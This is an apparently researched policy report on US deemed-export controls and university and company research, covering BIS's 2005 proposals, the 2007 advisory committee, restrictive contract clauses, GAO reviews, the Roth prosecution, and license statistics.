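The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the inspector general's recommendations out for comment on March 28, 2005. Its *Revision and Clarification of Deemed Export Related Regulatory Requirements* (2005) was an advance notice, which an agency uses to gather views before it drafts a rule. BIS also proposed to qualify its existing advice that a foreign graduate student needs no license to work on fundamental research, by warning that a license might be necessary if the student needed controlled technology to use equipment. BIS asked for figures on how many foreign nationals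 the changes would affect and what compliance would cost.

The Commerce Department counted 311 comments from 188 organizations and individuals, including 108 academic institutions or associations (Federal Register, 2006). Almost all of those who discussed the proposed use of country of birth opposed it. Many argued that citizenship, unlike birthplace, shows a chosen loyalty, and some companies feared that asking employees where they were born would violate discrimination and privacy laws.

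For universities, the equipment proposal was the more immediate threat, as the Council on Governmental Relations' *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* put it. COGR's president, Katharina Phillips, collected estimates from member universities. Phillips (2005), in *Comment letter on Department of Commerce recommendations on deemed export controls*, reported the following:

- At some universities close to 6,000 people on campus could need licenses, about six times the number that BIS then handled in a year for the whole country.
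- One university had more than 50,000 pieces of equipment that had cost over $5,000 each. Another had more than 70,000 pieces, and one university system had almost 140,000.
- Several universities expected to spend as much as $5 million each to classify their equipment and apply for licenses, and up to $1 million a year after that.
- Universities with a lot of equipment expected the initial work to take 40,000 to 60,000 hours, or roughly 20 to 30 people working full time for a year.

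These figures count the people and equipment a university might have to check, not the licenses it would have needed. The estimate of 6,000 people assumes that any foreign student or researcher might learn to use any controlled instrument on campus. Phillips defended that assumption, arguing that scientists on an open campus visit each other's laboratories and join in experiments without notice. But she acknowledged that universities could not estimate the number of licenses with any precision. The equipment counts included everything above a price threshold, whether or not it was controlled. Phillips did report that every campus surveyed had thousands of items under anti-terrorism controls, but those controls affect the nationals of only a few countries.

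BIS also noticed that many commenters gave the number or share of foreign nationals in their organizations but generally did not say how many of their instruments involved controlled "use" technology. Without both numbers, nobody could calculate how many students the change would have affected.

Universities mostly predicted compliance costs, but they also predicted a chilling effect. Phillips expected that waiting for a license would often effectively exclude a student, and that the best foreign students would study elsewhere. She also thought that some scientists would give up research rather than work behind locked doors. As evidence, she cited universities' experience with new security rules for "select agents", which are dangerous germs and toxins. The comparison was reasonable because laboratories were already subject to those rules, but she gave no count of abandoned projects.

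International applications to American graduate schools were already falling for other reasons. Phillips cited survey data showing a drop of 28% for fall 2004 and another 5% for fall 2005. BIS had not changed the definition of "use", so the proposal can explain little of that decline. If BIS had adopted the change in 2005, its effect would have been hard to separate from the effects of visa delays and growing competition from foreign universities.

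The most useful evidence came from companies that told BIS the change would make little practical difference, because they already read the definition of "use" with an "or". They had evidently been able to run laboratories under the stricter reading. Their experience makes the most alarming predictions less plausible for companies, but it is weaker evidence about universities, where far more people share instruments and few have ever applied for a license. These companies may also have kept foreign employees away from machines, or sought licenses for them, when BIS's reading required neither. If so, the stricter reading had already had a mild chilling effect that they had not complained about.

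Nearly everyone who commented would have borne some of the burden of the rule. They may still have been right, and they knew their laboratories better than the inspectors did, but they had a strong incentive to assume the worst reading of the rule and the largest number of licenses. The inspector general had the opposite bias, since his office was responsible for finding weaknesses in the controls and would not have had to run a laboratory under them.

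### Why BIS kept "and"

BIS withdrew the proposals on May 31, 2006. It now held that all six activities must be present, although its senior officials had accepted "and/or" two years earlier. BIS explained that the definition dated from the Cold War, when Western governments worried that Soviet-bloc countries would copy their equipment. Someone who knows how to do all six might be able to reproduce or improve a machine, while someone who can only operate it probably could not. Changing the definition to "or" would have added many license applications "without a corresponding benefit to national security."

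This reasoning fits some equipment better than others. A student who can run a fermenter but not repair it is unlikely to build a copy. But the inspector general was also concerned about what a person could grow in a fermenter, and knowing how to operate one may be enough for that.

BIS also kept citizenship as its test, reasoning that taking a new nationality is better evidence of a person's allegiance than where they were born. It attributed that decision largely to the public comments.

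But universities lost the argument about the exclusion. COGR had argued that the results of research can't be separated from the process of getting them, so the exclusion had to cover instruments as well. BIS replied in the Federal Register that the exclusion covers the product of research, not its conduct, and that the exception for existing statutes in President Reagan's 1985 directive allowed controls on the conduct of research. A foreign student could keep operating the fermenter only because operating it was just one of six activities. If the same student needed the technology for all six, the university might still need a license.

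### The advisory committee's findings

Some commenters had gone further and asked BIS to abolish the deemed-export rule. BIS referred such questions to the new Deemed Export Advisory Committee, chaired by Norman Augustine, the retired head of the defense company Lockheed Martin. Its members included university leaders, the chief executive of a chip-equipment maker and two former senior officials of the Central Intelligence Agency, so it represented both the regulated organizations and the security agencies.

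The committee's December 2007 report concluded that the rule no longer served its purpose. Most scientific knowledge was by then available from other countries, so even a perfect American system would not keep it from an enemy. Members found the rules complex and often vague, and thought that many universities and companies either did not know about them or had found ways to avoid needing licenses.

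They also thought the control list was far too broad. It included police handcuffs, hunting rifles and mass-market computers. Industry was partly to blame for this. When the government once asked companies to propose a shorter list, their combined suggestions came to more than 600 pages, because no company would agree that its own technology was not critical.

There were also easy ways around the rule. A foreign-born person could become a US citizen, learn whatever an employer taught and then return to their native country. A university could teach controlled material in any course listed in its public catalog. Two foreign nationals could each learn three of the six "use" activities and combine their knowledge without either needing a license. The committee nevertheless advised BIS to keep "and" if it did not adopt the rest of the plan, because people understood the word reasonably well and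 it let research continue.

These findings support the complaint that the rules were confusing, but they don't show how much research the confusion prevented. The committee took testimony and toured laboratories but gave no count of abandoned projects or lost staff. Some of its findings suggest the effect was limited, since if many organizations had never heard of the rule or had easily avoided it, it cannot have deterred much of their work.

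### High walls around small fields

The committee wanted the government to build "high walls" around "small fields", meaning strict protection for a few technologies with major military consequences and little or none for the rest. Its candidates for strict protection included nuclear weapons technology, toxic biological agents, cryptography and stealth. Outside experts would review the control list every year, and anyone who wanted to keep an item on it would have to justify it.

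Individual cases would go through seven questions in order:

| Question | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Do the person's loyalties lie with a country of concern? | Refusal |
| 2. Has the military classified the information? | Refusal, with rare exceptions |
| 3. Is its military use truly significant? | Refusal |
| 4. Is the knowledge readily available abroad? | No license needed, with few exceptions |
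| 5. Is the activity fundamental research? | No license needed |
| 6. Is the organization a "Trusted Entity"? | The organization decides for itself |
| 7. Could the release still do material harm? | The government weighs the harm against the benefits |

A company or university could become a Trusted Entity by training its staff, reporting who received controlled information and accepting yearly audits. It could then move people and knowledge among its own laboratories, including those of foreign subsidiaries it controlled, without separate licenses.

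The committee's plan would have freed a great deal of research, but it would have barred foreign employees from getting deemed-export licenses for technology of truly significant military use. BIS usually granted deemed-export licenses under the existing rules, often with conditions, so a company working on cryptography might have been worse off under the plan.

Taken literally, the committee's proposal would have had the government judge a researcher's loyalty before anyone asked whether the work was fundamental research. That order is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that such research should remain free of licensing. The loyalty review would also have revived a version of the inspector general's idea by considering country of birth, along with past residence and activities. Burns (2007), an export lawyer, complained that the committee had left it unclear whether permanent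 residents would keep their exemption.

The most important change for unpublished work was a new definition of fundamental research, which would have covered "curiosity-driven research seeking new knowledge" as well as research that no contract or regulation barred from publication. A company scientist doing exploratory work might have qualified even if the company kept the results secret, a decision that ends the protection under the EAR.

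### The response in 2008

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a statement on February 6, 2008, that it had completed its internal review and was beginning to consult the other agencies that shared responsibility for export controls, according to Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased*. BIS announced that its head, Mario Mancuso, had ordered it to act on some recommendations immediately, while others needed support from those agencies.

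Nine days later, twelve business organizations wrote to the Commerce Secretary to question whether the committee's recommendations were practical. The National Foreign Trade Council announced the letter in *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). Companies had been pressing for a simpler remedy. Shortly before the committee finished, WTTL's *BIS Drafting Intra-Company License Exception Rule* (2007) reported that BIS was preparing an exception that would let companies share controlled technology with their own foreign employees without individual licenses. The exception was close to what a coalition of industry groups had recommended.

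BIS took up the idea of outside experts by creating the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee to advise it on new technologies and deemed exports. But it did not replace the licensing system with the seven questions.

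## Restricted university contracts and the Roth prosecution

BIS dropped its proposals on laboratory equipment in 2006, so foreign students could keep using most university instruments without a license. But a university could still lose the research exclusion through the terms of a contract. Some sponsors wanted to approve publications or bar foreigners from a project, even on unclassified work. Accepting either condition could bring the results under export controls, so universities had to negotiate, accept the restriction or decline the money. Twenty universities counted these clauses, so the clauses are better documented than most complaints about the rules. One professor went to prison after ignoring the terms of a restricted contract he worked under.

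### How a clause removes the exclusion

The clause universities encountered most often was the Defense Department's "Disclosure of Information" clause, which they called the 7000 clause after its number. It barred a contractor from releasing any unclassified information about the contract to outsiders without written approval from the contracting officer, who handles the contract for the agency. The contractor had to request approval at least 45 days before release and put a similar requirement in every subcontract, so a company that hired a university to do basic research would pass the restriction on to the university.

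In 2004, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and COGR sent the White House their task force's report on such clauses, *Restrictions on Research Awards*. One of its examples is a professor doing basic research on remote sensing, in an area that the munitions list covers. If the team is free to publish, its results are fundamental research, and any foreign students on the team need no license to see them. But the university needs a State Department license to show those students the same results if it accepts the 7000 clause unchanged. The exclusion is lost even if the contracting officer approves every paper, because the officer has the power to refuse.

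A small change of wording can prevent this. Some universities got sponsors to replace the clause with a 30-day period in which the sponsor could review and comment on a paper. The task force advised universities to set a firm time limit on any review and keep its scope narrow.

Restrictions on people work in a similar way. One Air Force clause stated that the arms rules controlled all equipment and technical data produced under the contract. The contractor needed a license and the contracting officer's written approval before giving a foreign person access to any of it. In the 2004 report, no agency had put this clause in a direct award to a university, but companies had passed it on to universities 13 times.

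Less obvious terms can have the same effect. In 2007 the Defense Department offered fellowships for basic research that it intended to be unclassified, but required each fellow to hold a secret-level security clearance, which foreigners can rarely get. Two universities concluded that this requirement could count as a national security control and end the work's exclusion from export controls.

### The two surveys

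The 20 universities on the task force behind the 2004 report, including MIT, Stanford and several large state universities, logged restrictive clauses in federally funded awards for about six months from August 2003. The same 20 repeated the exercise in the second half of 2007, and COGR and AAU published the results as *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008).

| | 2003–2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
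| Restrictive clauses | 138 | 180 |
| Universities negotiated different wording | 60 | 84 |
| Universities accepted the clause as proposed | 40 | 38 |
| Universities refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| Still unsettled when the count closed | 23 | 42 |

Of the clauses that had been settled, about 13% in the first survey and 12% in the second ended with the university refusing the award. That makes up to 31 refused awards in roughly a year of counting, or one or two per university. The number may be a little lower, because in 2007 an award with two bad clauses could be counted twice.

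About half the clauses in each survey came from the Defense Department through a company. The total number of clauses rose by 42 between the surveys, but restrictions on publication and on foreign nationals both fell slightly. The increase came from clauses mentioning export controls and from other limits on access, such as sponsors claiming ownership of the results. COGR and AAU thought agencies and companies had become more cautious. They also acknowledged that universities might have become better at spotting restrictions, and that the second survey's reporting form was more refined.

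The surveys don't give the total number of awards, so they can't show how common restrictive clauses were. The associations that ran them were campaigning against the clauses, but the universities reported specific contract terms, which are harder to exaggerate than general complaints. The 2004 analysis also left out restrictions that companies imposed when spending their own money. The figures therefore cover government-funded university research and provide little evidence about work that a company funds and keeps private.

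Most of the refusals were probably not chilling effects in the narrow sense. All but one of the 20 universities had a formal policy against restrictions on publishing, and most also had a policy or practice against excluding foreigners from research. The University of Pennsylvania was not in the survey, but its *Policy Concerning the Exclusion of Foreign Nationals from Specific Research Areas* (1988) already ruled out discrimination by citizenship in research, with exceptions only after a review. The deemed-export rule gave a university with such a policy another reason to refuse these awards, but it would probably have refused many of them without the rule.

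The evidence of confusion is better. Universities disagreed about whether they could accept the same clause without losing the exclusion, and one would decline an award on terms that another found acceptable. DARPA, a Defense Department research agency, used a clause that required approval for publications but exempted "contracted fundamental research." The universities in the survey argued at length about whether this was a restriction at all. In another case, a university had been working on a DARPA project for a year when the company in charge told it that DARPA wanted every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. Neither that university nor another on the project had agreed to this in its subcontract, and both protested.

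Some of the caution came from the government. According to COGR and AAU, contracting officers varied widely in how well they understood the rules and sometimes added restrictions to protect themselves, whether appropriate or not. If so, officials' fear of a breach brought otherwise exempt research under the controls.

Negotiation also took time. Of the 74 cases for which the first survey had data on duration, universities settled 19 within a month, but 22 took more than three months. In one multimillion-dollar project, a university said from the start that it could not accept limits on publishing or foreign staff. It spent seven months getting the publication clause changed. The Defense Department then told the company in charge that no foreigners could take part. By the time of the report, the university seemed likely to reject the contract.

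In 2007, only three universities accepted the 7000 clause as written, in 11 cases altogether. All three had secure facilities and allowed restricted work under a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. Such a plan lets the research go ahead, but in several cases graduate students could not take part.

The surveys had some effect on policy. In June 2008 the Defense Department told its staff in a memorandum that they should not restrict publication or foreign participation in fundamental research, except in rare cases approved by senior officials. AAU announced the survey had been part of the reason for the memorandum. In 2013 the department changed the 7000 clause so that researchers no longer needed approval to release results if the contracting officer had determined in writing that the project was fundamental research.

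Universities still depended on getting the officer's written certification. According to its *Federal Clauses that May be Problematic*, the University of Texas at El Paso treats a project under the clause as restricted if it involves sensitive defense information, such as export-controlled data, and the officer has not certified the results in writing.

### What GAO found on campus

In 2006, staff from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, visited 13 universities to examine how they handled export controls. They chose the universities for their foreign student populations, license applications and federal funding, and interviewed vice chancellors for research, compliance directors and university lawyers. The GAO (2006) reported that these universities concentrated almost entirely on fundamental research, in fields that included artificial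 intelligence, robotics and nanotechnology. The universities screened proposed contracts closely and tried to remove restrictions. If that failed, several sometimes rejected the work.

When a project involved controlled technology, universities often rearranged the work to avoid needing a license. One university staffed a project only with people who needed no license, such as US citizens and permanent residents. Others moved controlled work to off-campus laboratories. All six university-run laboratories that GAO visited controlled access with measures such as badges and computer passwords, which were less common on the main campuses.

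The staffing decision is a borderline case of chilling. The project went ahead, but foreign students who might have joined it lost the chance even though the government had not refused a license. Some officials told GAO that applying for a license was slow and complicated, which suggests that the process deterred them more than doubt about the law did. Moving work to a secure laboratory is closer to a compliance cost, though it can also exclude students who work on campus.

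Universities hardly used the licensing system. BIS processed 865 deemed-export applications in fiscal year 2006, and 99.7% came from industry. Only two universities had applied in the previous few years. This could mean that the exclusion covered nearly everything universities did, that they were avoiding controlled work, or that they were unknowingly breaking the rules. Officials at the State and Commerce Departments worried about the last possibility, but GAO found that neither department had analyzed the data it would need to find out.

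GAO (2020) returned to the subject, visiting nine universities of different sizes and interviewing four university associations. It cautioned that the nine did not represent all universities. Officials at four complained that Defense Department staff interpreted the export rules inconsistently and misunderstood fundamental research. Officials at three had seen contract clauses that were irrelevant or contradicted other terms. Officials at two thought the department's program officers, who manage the science, disagreed with its contracting officers about what the rules meant.

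The Defense Department admitted that some of its officials had been inconsistent. It offered training on export controls but did not require program or contracting officers to take it. It planned to address the problem with a checklist for program officers. GAO pointed out that the checklist might not solve the problem, because contracting officers can add a restriction after a program officer has described the work as fundamental, and only contracting officers have the authority to certify work as fundamental.

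The complaint about confused contracting staff persisted through two surveys, two memoranda and a change to the clause. The government's acknowledgment makes the complaint more credible than it would be from the universities alone. It is unclear how much research was lost as a result, because GAO's interviews show what kinds of problems occurred but not how often.

Universities also told GAO in both reviews that official guidance was written for industry. In fiscal year 2019 the State Department's export-control office took part in 52 outreach events, two of them specifically for universities. BIS took part in more than 80, six of them specifically for universities. Clearer advice would have been an easy way to reduce accidental chilling of research, but neither agency seems to have made it a priority.

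### The case against J. Reece Roth

J. Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and an expert on plasma, a gas of charged particles. He owned a minority share in a local company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, where his former student Daniel Sherman was a principal. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, recounted the facts of his case in *United States v. Roth* (2011).

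In May 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to design plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use plasma to steer an aircraft. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. Sherman told him that the money came from budget category "6.2," which Roth knew implied export controls. In the second phase, which involved testing the actuators, Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the work was subject to those controls. The contract and subcontract also incorporated rules that barred foreign nationals from the project.

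Roth nevertheless proposed to use two graduate students, Truman Bonds, who was American, and Xin Dai, who was Chinese. Sherman objected to Dai. Roth and Sherman agreed that Bonds would work with the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. But Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also used the Force Stand, a device built to test the actuators and collect data. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the stand several times.

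Dai was close to finishing a doctorate, and Roth wanted Nourgostar to take over. When Sherman resisted, Roth asked the university for support and spoke to Robin Witherspoon, its export control officer. Roth told her that the project was military but argued that its subject was already public. Witherspoon concluded that the data was controlled and told him so, and Dai stopped working on the project. She knew that Roth was about to lecture in China and warned him to take nothing from the second phase with him. Roth promised Sherman that he wouldn't.

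On May 16, 2006, Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop. The laptop contained a proposal to DARPA that included controlled information from Boeing. Nobody opened the files on the drive or the laptop during the trip. But Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account. In the fall of 2007, he gave Nourgostar access to that paper.

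A grand jury indicted Roth in May 2008. That September a jury convicted him on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, 15 of exporting defense articles or services without a license, and one of wire fraud. In 2009 the court sentenced him to four years in prison.

Roth made three arguments on appeal, and the court rejected them all in January 2011:

- **The data was not military.** The project would have tested the actuators on a commercial aircraft before putting them on a military one, and Roth left before either happened. The court held that the arms rules cover every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone.
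- **The jury instructions were wrong.** Roth wanted the government to have to prove he knew that the items were on the munitions list. The court held that it only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.
- **He did not knowingly export the DARPA proposal.** Roth had never opened the file. The court found enough evidence that he knew what was in it, since it built on the same technology and he had discussed the Boeing information with Sherman.

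### Ordinary research or knowing disregard?

Parts of the case look like ordinary academic life. Roth took on the graduate students he thought best suited to the work, traveled with a laptop full of old files and had a student email him a paper. The appeals court's opinion doesn't describe him selling secrets or working for a foreign government. He also brought the question to the university himself, which someone trying to hide a crime would be unlikely to do.

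But the evidence of knowing disregard is much stronger. Roth had signed a document stating that the work was controlled and had taken part in an arrangement meant to keep Dai away from the data. Both his business partner and the export officer then warned him about the China trip, and he took the material anyway. The trial judge told the jury that it could not convict Roth for a mistake, for negligence or for conduct he believed in good faith was lawful. The jury must therefore have concluded that Roth did not honestly believe he was allowed to do what he did.

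The case also offers little evidence about open research. Roth did not rely on the research exclusion in his appeal, and doing so would have been hard given the contract's restrictions. The ruling on early stages could worry a scientist whose basic work feeds into a weapons project, but it gives no new reason for concern to one who has an unrestricted grant and plans to publish.

People can still overreact to a justified prosecution. If Roth's conviction frightened researchers away from lawful work, one might expect universities to have stopped taking restricted contracts, or scientists to have dropped foreign students from open projects. A 2017 comparison by the University of Maryland Senate gives some evidence that universities did not stop taking restricted contracts. Michigan still allowed restricted research case by case if the department chair and dean approved the limits on publication.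 Another university in the comparison accepted such limits after a higher-level review, with a technology control plan in place before anyone signed a contract for export-controlled work.

Universities had extensive compliance systems by 2020. All nine that GAO visited required researchers to send proposals to an office that would flag export-control problems, and seven tracked their controlled items. Most of the universities that GAO visited in 2006, two years before Roth's indictment, already had someone responsible for export controls, so these systems can't simply be credited to his conviction. The two groups were also small and made up of different universities. The conviction may well have made professors take their export officers more seriously, but GAO's visits can't separate its influence from that of contract clauses, government outreach and growing concern about China.

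### Later penalties and disclosures

Later university cases were much milder. In June 2024 BIS settled with Indiana University over 42 shipments or other violations involving fruit flies that carried genes for part of the toxin ricin. The university's stock center had sent the flies without licenses to laboratories in 16 countries. The flies are common in basic research and never endangered public health, as BIS (2024) acknowledged in announcing the settlement.

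The maximum civil penalty was at least $364,992 per violation, or about $15 million in all. Indiana, which had reported the problem itself and cooperated with the investigation, paid nothing. BIS required it to train administrators and give two presentations about the case. BIS also imposed a one-year ban on certain exports but suspended it.

This is closer to a penalty for ordinary research than Roth's case was, since the scientists were exchanging standard laboratory animals. But they were shipping the animals abroad, so the case did not involve deemed exports. The research exclusion also does not cover physical goods. A cautious stock center might refuse foreign orders that need no license. It might also apply for the licenses it does need, which is what BIS wanted.

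Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Audit Requirement Imposed on University for Unlicensed Exports* (2024) describes an order that required a university to pay a penalty, carry out audits and submit two compliance reports. If the university did not comply, BIS could suspend its export privileges for a year.

BIS's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (August 2024) summarizes what universities had voluntarily reported to the agency over the previous ten years. At least nine disclosures involved deemed exports, and four of those involved technology released to Iranian nationals. The technology was mostly for electronics, telecommunications and aerospace. At least 12 disclosures involved biological and chemical materials, and at least nine involved exports to organizations on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that face special license requirements.

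Nine disclosures in ten years is very few for a country with more than a million foreign students, which is consistent with the exclusion covering most university research. But the figure includes only violations that universities noticed and chose to report. BIS blamed many of them on universities not understanding the deemed-export rule, and some other universities presumably misunderstood it and never found out. The universities that reported violations responded with mandatory training and systems to track foreign nationals' access to controlled technology, which add to the cost of compliance. The note mentions no penalties for the nine.

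At the time, BIS was encouraging universities to disclose possible violations. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reported that BIS had approached more than 20 universities about joining an outreach program. A university that read about both Roth and Indiana would have good reason to expect training after an honest mistake and prison only for people who ignore explicit warnings.

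### Pressure on the exclusion in 2026

In March 2026 President Reagan's 1985 directive was still in force, and the EAR still exempted research intended for publication. But in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown warned universities that the government was narrowing the protection in practice, mainly out of concern about China. The paper covers both adopted measures and proposals. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has since proposed new rules for federal grants.

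| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum on research security, 2021 | In force | Under its guidance, agencies collect more information from federally funded universities and require security programs |
| National Science Foundation award rules | In force | Restrict awards to people and institutions tied to certain foreign talent programs, and require security training |
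| BIOSECURE Act | Enacted in the defense act for fiscal 2026 | Bars the use of designated biotechnology companies' equipment and services in federally funded work |
| Protecting American Research and Talent Act | Introduced September 2025 | Would deny federal money for fundamental research with many Chinese universities and other listed organizations |
| Amendment on tracking researchers | Left out of the defense act for fiscal 2026 | Would have made universities follow some defense-funded researchers after they left |
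| OMB grant rules | Proposed; universities commented in July 2026 | Would restrict how scientists communicate findings, according to AAU |

The adopted measures attach conditions to federal money without changing the definition of fundamental research in the export rules. The fundamental research exclusion doesn't oblige the government to pay for a collaboration. If Congress passed the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, the joint research could remain exempt from licensing and still lose its funding.

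The failed amendment would have gone further into export control by covering university employees on Pentagon-funded research related to items under dual-use controls. Universities would have had to tell the Commerce Department if these employees later worked with designated foreign organizations, and the researchers would also have had to report for a time. A scientist might have turned down such a project to avoid the reporting requirements, even if the research was open. That would have been a chilling effect, but it is only a prediction because Congress didn't adopt the proposal.

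The grant proposal could matter more for the exclusion. AAU (2026) objected that it would restrict the communication of scientific findings and discourage international collaboration. AAU represents the universities that would have to comply, so its reading may be the least favorable one. But if a final rule let agencies withhold approval for publication, it could take grant-funded research out of the exclusion, as the 7000 clause did with contract research. Even if BIS did not change its own rules, universities would then have to consider licenses for foreign students on projects that had never needed them.

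## Licenses for foreign employees in company laboratories

Companies file nearly all deemed-export license applications because they keep much of their research secret, which means they can't use the research exclusion for it. Unpublished AI research also falls outside the exclusion, so company licensing is a closer precedent than the university disputes. The government has also counted applications and refusals, so the evidence is not only anecdotal.

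### One engineer's license

Suppose that in 2007 a chip company wanted to hire a Chinese citizen who had just finished a doctorate in the United States. The job was to design processors, using technology that needed a license for China. According to the description that BIS gave the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, the application would have gone through these steps:

1. The company worked out where its technology fell on the Commerce Control List. If it was unsure, it could ask BIS for an official classification.
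2. It sent BIS the engineer's passport, visa and résumé. The résumé could have no gap longer than 30 days and had to summarize the engineer's scientific papers and conference talks.
3. It explained what technology the engineer would see, where and for what job, and whether similar technology was available abroad. BIS also expected to hear about the engineer's special skills and ties to both countries, such as family and bank accounts.
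4. BIS had nine days to refer the application to the Defense and State Departments, and in some cases to the Energy Department. They had 30 days to respond. Meanwhile the FBI checked the engineer's name and the CIA supplied any information it had.
5. If the departments disagreed, the case went to a series of committees and, in theory, to the President. A case that reached the cabinet-level board could take 90 days.
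6. An approved license normally lasted two years, or up to three to match the engineer's visa.

The official processing time excluded any period when BIS put the application on hold to ask the company for more information, so the wait could be longer than the deadlines.

The engineer could start work while waiting for the license, but not with the controlled technology. A large company probably had enough other work to keep a new employee busy, but a start-up with one secret chip might have had none. A two-month wait would matter little for a permanent job but would take up most of a summer internship.

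Finding out whether a license is necessary can take longer than getting one. In fiscal year 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 201 days to answer a request for an official classification and 38 days to process a license application, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The classification requests covered all kinds of goods and software, and companies can classify their own technology without asking BIS. But a company that wants an official answer before it hires someone would still face the longer wait even if licensing were faster.

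### Conditions and technology control plans

An approved license rarely gave the employee full access. The advisory committee published sample conditions for a chip and computer engineer. These barred the engineer from receiving technology for circuits with gate lengths below 13 nanometers, or for designing the lithography machines that print circuits. The engineer also could not help design computers above a set performance level or have access to "neural network technology," a specialty at the time and now the basis of most AI.

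These conditions partly took the place of refusals. Defense Department officials told GAO in 2002 that they would have recommended rejecting many of the applications if the conditions had not been available. The low refusal rate therefore makes the system look more permissive than it was. The committee described a hypothetical researcher who is the best candidate to lead a project but whose license doesn't allow access to some of the information the project needs. The company might reasonably hire someone else, and the government would still count the license as approved.

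Companies also had to write a technology control plan so that the employee saw only what the license allowed. BIS suggested that a plan cover management's commitment to compliance, physical and computer security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. For the chip engineer, this might mean a badge that doesn't open one laboratory and a network account that can't access its files.

Intel, AMD and Qualcomm told the committee that they already had several layers of protection for their trade secrets, since a leak to a competitor could threaten their profits or even their survival. Several of the companies that testified were among the largest holders of deemed-export licenses, and the committee thought their programs were well designed. A control plan probably added little to their security costs, but it added a different kind of barrier. Trade-secret protection mainly keeps information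 from outsiders, whereas a deemed-export license can require a company to withhold information from one member of a team because of that person's nationality.

Commerce enforcement officials told GAO for its 2011 report that many small and medium-sized employers had no mechanisms for protecting sensitive technology. These employers would have needed to create them, perhaps for a single foreign employee.

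The government hardly checked whether companies followed the license conditions. In 2002, Commerce officials said that monitoring was a low priority and that their enforcement staff couldn't judge whether a circuit's features were too small or monitor what colleagues said to each other. Commerce started a monitoring program in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing competing priorities and its budget. Companies that complied therefore restricted conversations among their own engineers even though violators were unlikely to be caught.

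### How many applications BIS refused

The committee published these figures for deemed-export applications:

| Fiscal year | Applications | Approved | Returned without action | Rejected | Processing days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 706 | 84% | 16% | Under 1% | 87 |
| 2003 | 846 | 92% | 7% | Under 1% | 62 |
| 2004 | 995 | 87% | 13% | Under 1% | 42 |
| 2005 | 707 | 89% | 10% | Under 1% | 40 |
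| 2006 | 865 | 87% | 13% | About 0% | 40 |
| 2007 | 1,056 | 85% | 14% | Under 1% | 40 |

BIS rejected only 24 applications in the most recent five years that the committee counted. The processing times leave out days on hold.

GAO's figures for fiscal 2001 look even more favorable, with 822 approvals and three rejections, but they omit applications that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned without a decision. The bureau's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002* lists 1,026 deemed-export cases for the previous year, so BIS probably returned about 200 and approved about 80%. The same report lists 1,016 cases for fiscal 2002, far more than the committee's 706. Neither source explains the difference, so the growth that the table shows after 2002 may partly reflect differences in how cases were counted.

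BIS returned about 20 applications for every one it rejected. Some were incomplete, but others came from companies that didn't need a license. Those companies did unnecessary paperwork and may have needlessly kept an employee away from the technology. That would be a mild form of chilling, though the figures do not separate these cases from incomplete applications.

Even a federal agency could misjudge whether it needed a license. The National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licenses because of Commerce's advice about what counted as "use" of laboratory equipment. GAO reported in 2011 that Commerce processed the applications over 17 months and then told the institutes they no longer needed to apply. The definition of "use" had not changed in the meantime. A small company with no contacts in Washington would be unlikely to judge the requirement any better.

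Three companies filed 54% of the license applications that BIS processed in 2006. In the committee's breakdown by field, telecommunications, electronics and high-performance computers made up 85% of applications. Chinese citizens accounted for 73% of the licenses approved in 2001. The approval rates therefore mainly describe large technology companies that employed Chinese engineers and knew the process well.

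The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued separate deemed-export statistics for 2018–2022, but its later annual reports give processing times for all licenses together, most of which have nothing to do with employees. BIS processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The average was 60 days in 2024.

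An employer may wait longer for a license for a Chinese engineer. Applications involving China took about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, Shepardson reported for Reuters. *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022* (Sumaira FH, 2023) quotes a Commerce official's testimony that BIS denied or returned about 26% of China applications that year. Those applications included deemed exports, but the official did not say how many. In October 2022, BIS exempted certain deemed exports of advanced-chip technology, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, so later counts are not comparable with earlier ones.

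### Why so few refusals?

One explanation is that the rule did little harm. If BIS rejected fewer than one application in a hundred and usually decided within two months, a company that knew this had little reason to drop a good candidate. About 30% of the licenses BIS processed each year were renewals or upgrades, so many foreign engineers evidently stayed in controlled work for years. One complaint the committee heard was about the burden of compliance, and it came from companies that did apply. They said applications involved too much effort and lost productivity, considering how few BIS refused.

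The other explanation is that companies only applied for people they expected BIS to approve. A manager who expected a refusal, or who couldn't pause the work for two months, could hire a US citizen instead, and the government would have no application to count. Its count would also miss research that a company never proposed because the obvious person to lead it was foreign.

There is some evidence of this selection in other parts of the licensing system, where refusal rates can be low even when many companies avoid applying. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS and export lawyers have said approval rates for Chinese companies on the Entity List are high partly because most exporters don't apply if they expect a denial. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the State Department denied 0.7% of arms-export applications in fiscal 2021, under rules that universities and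 satellite makers blamed for lost projects and sales. Half the space companies that the Defense Department surveyed in 2007 had also held back from applying.

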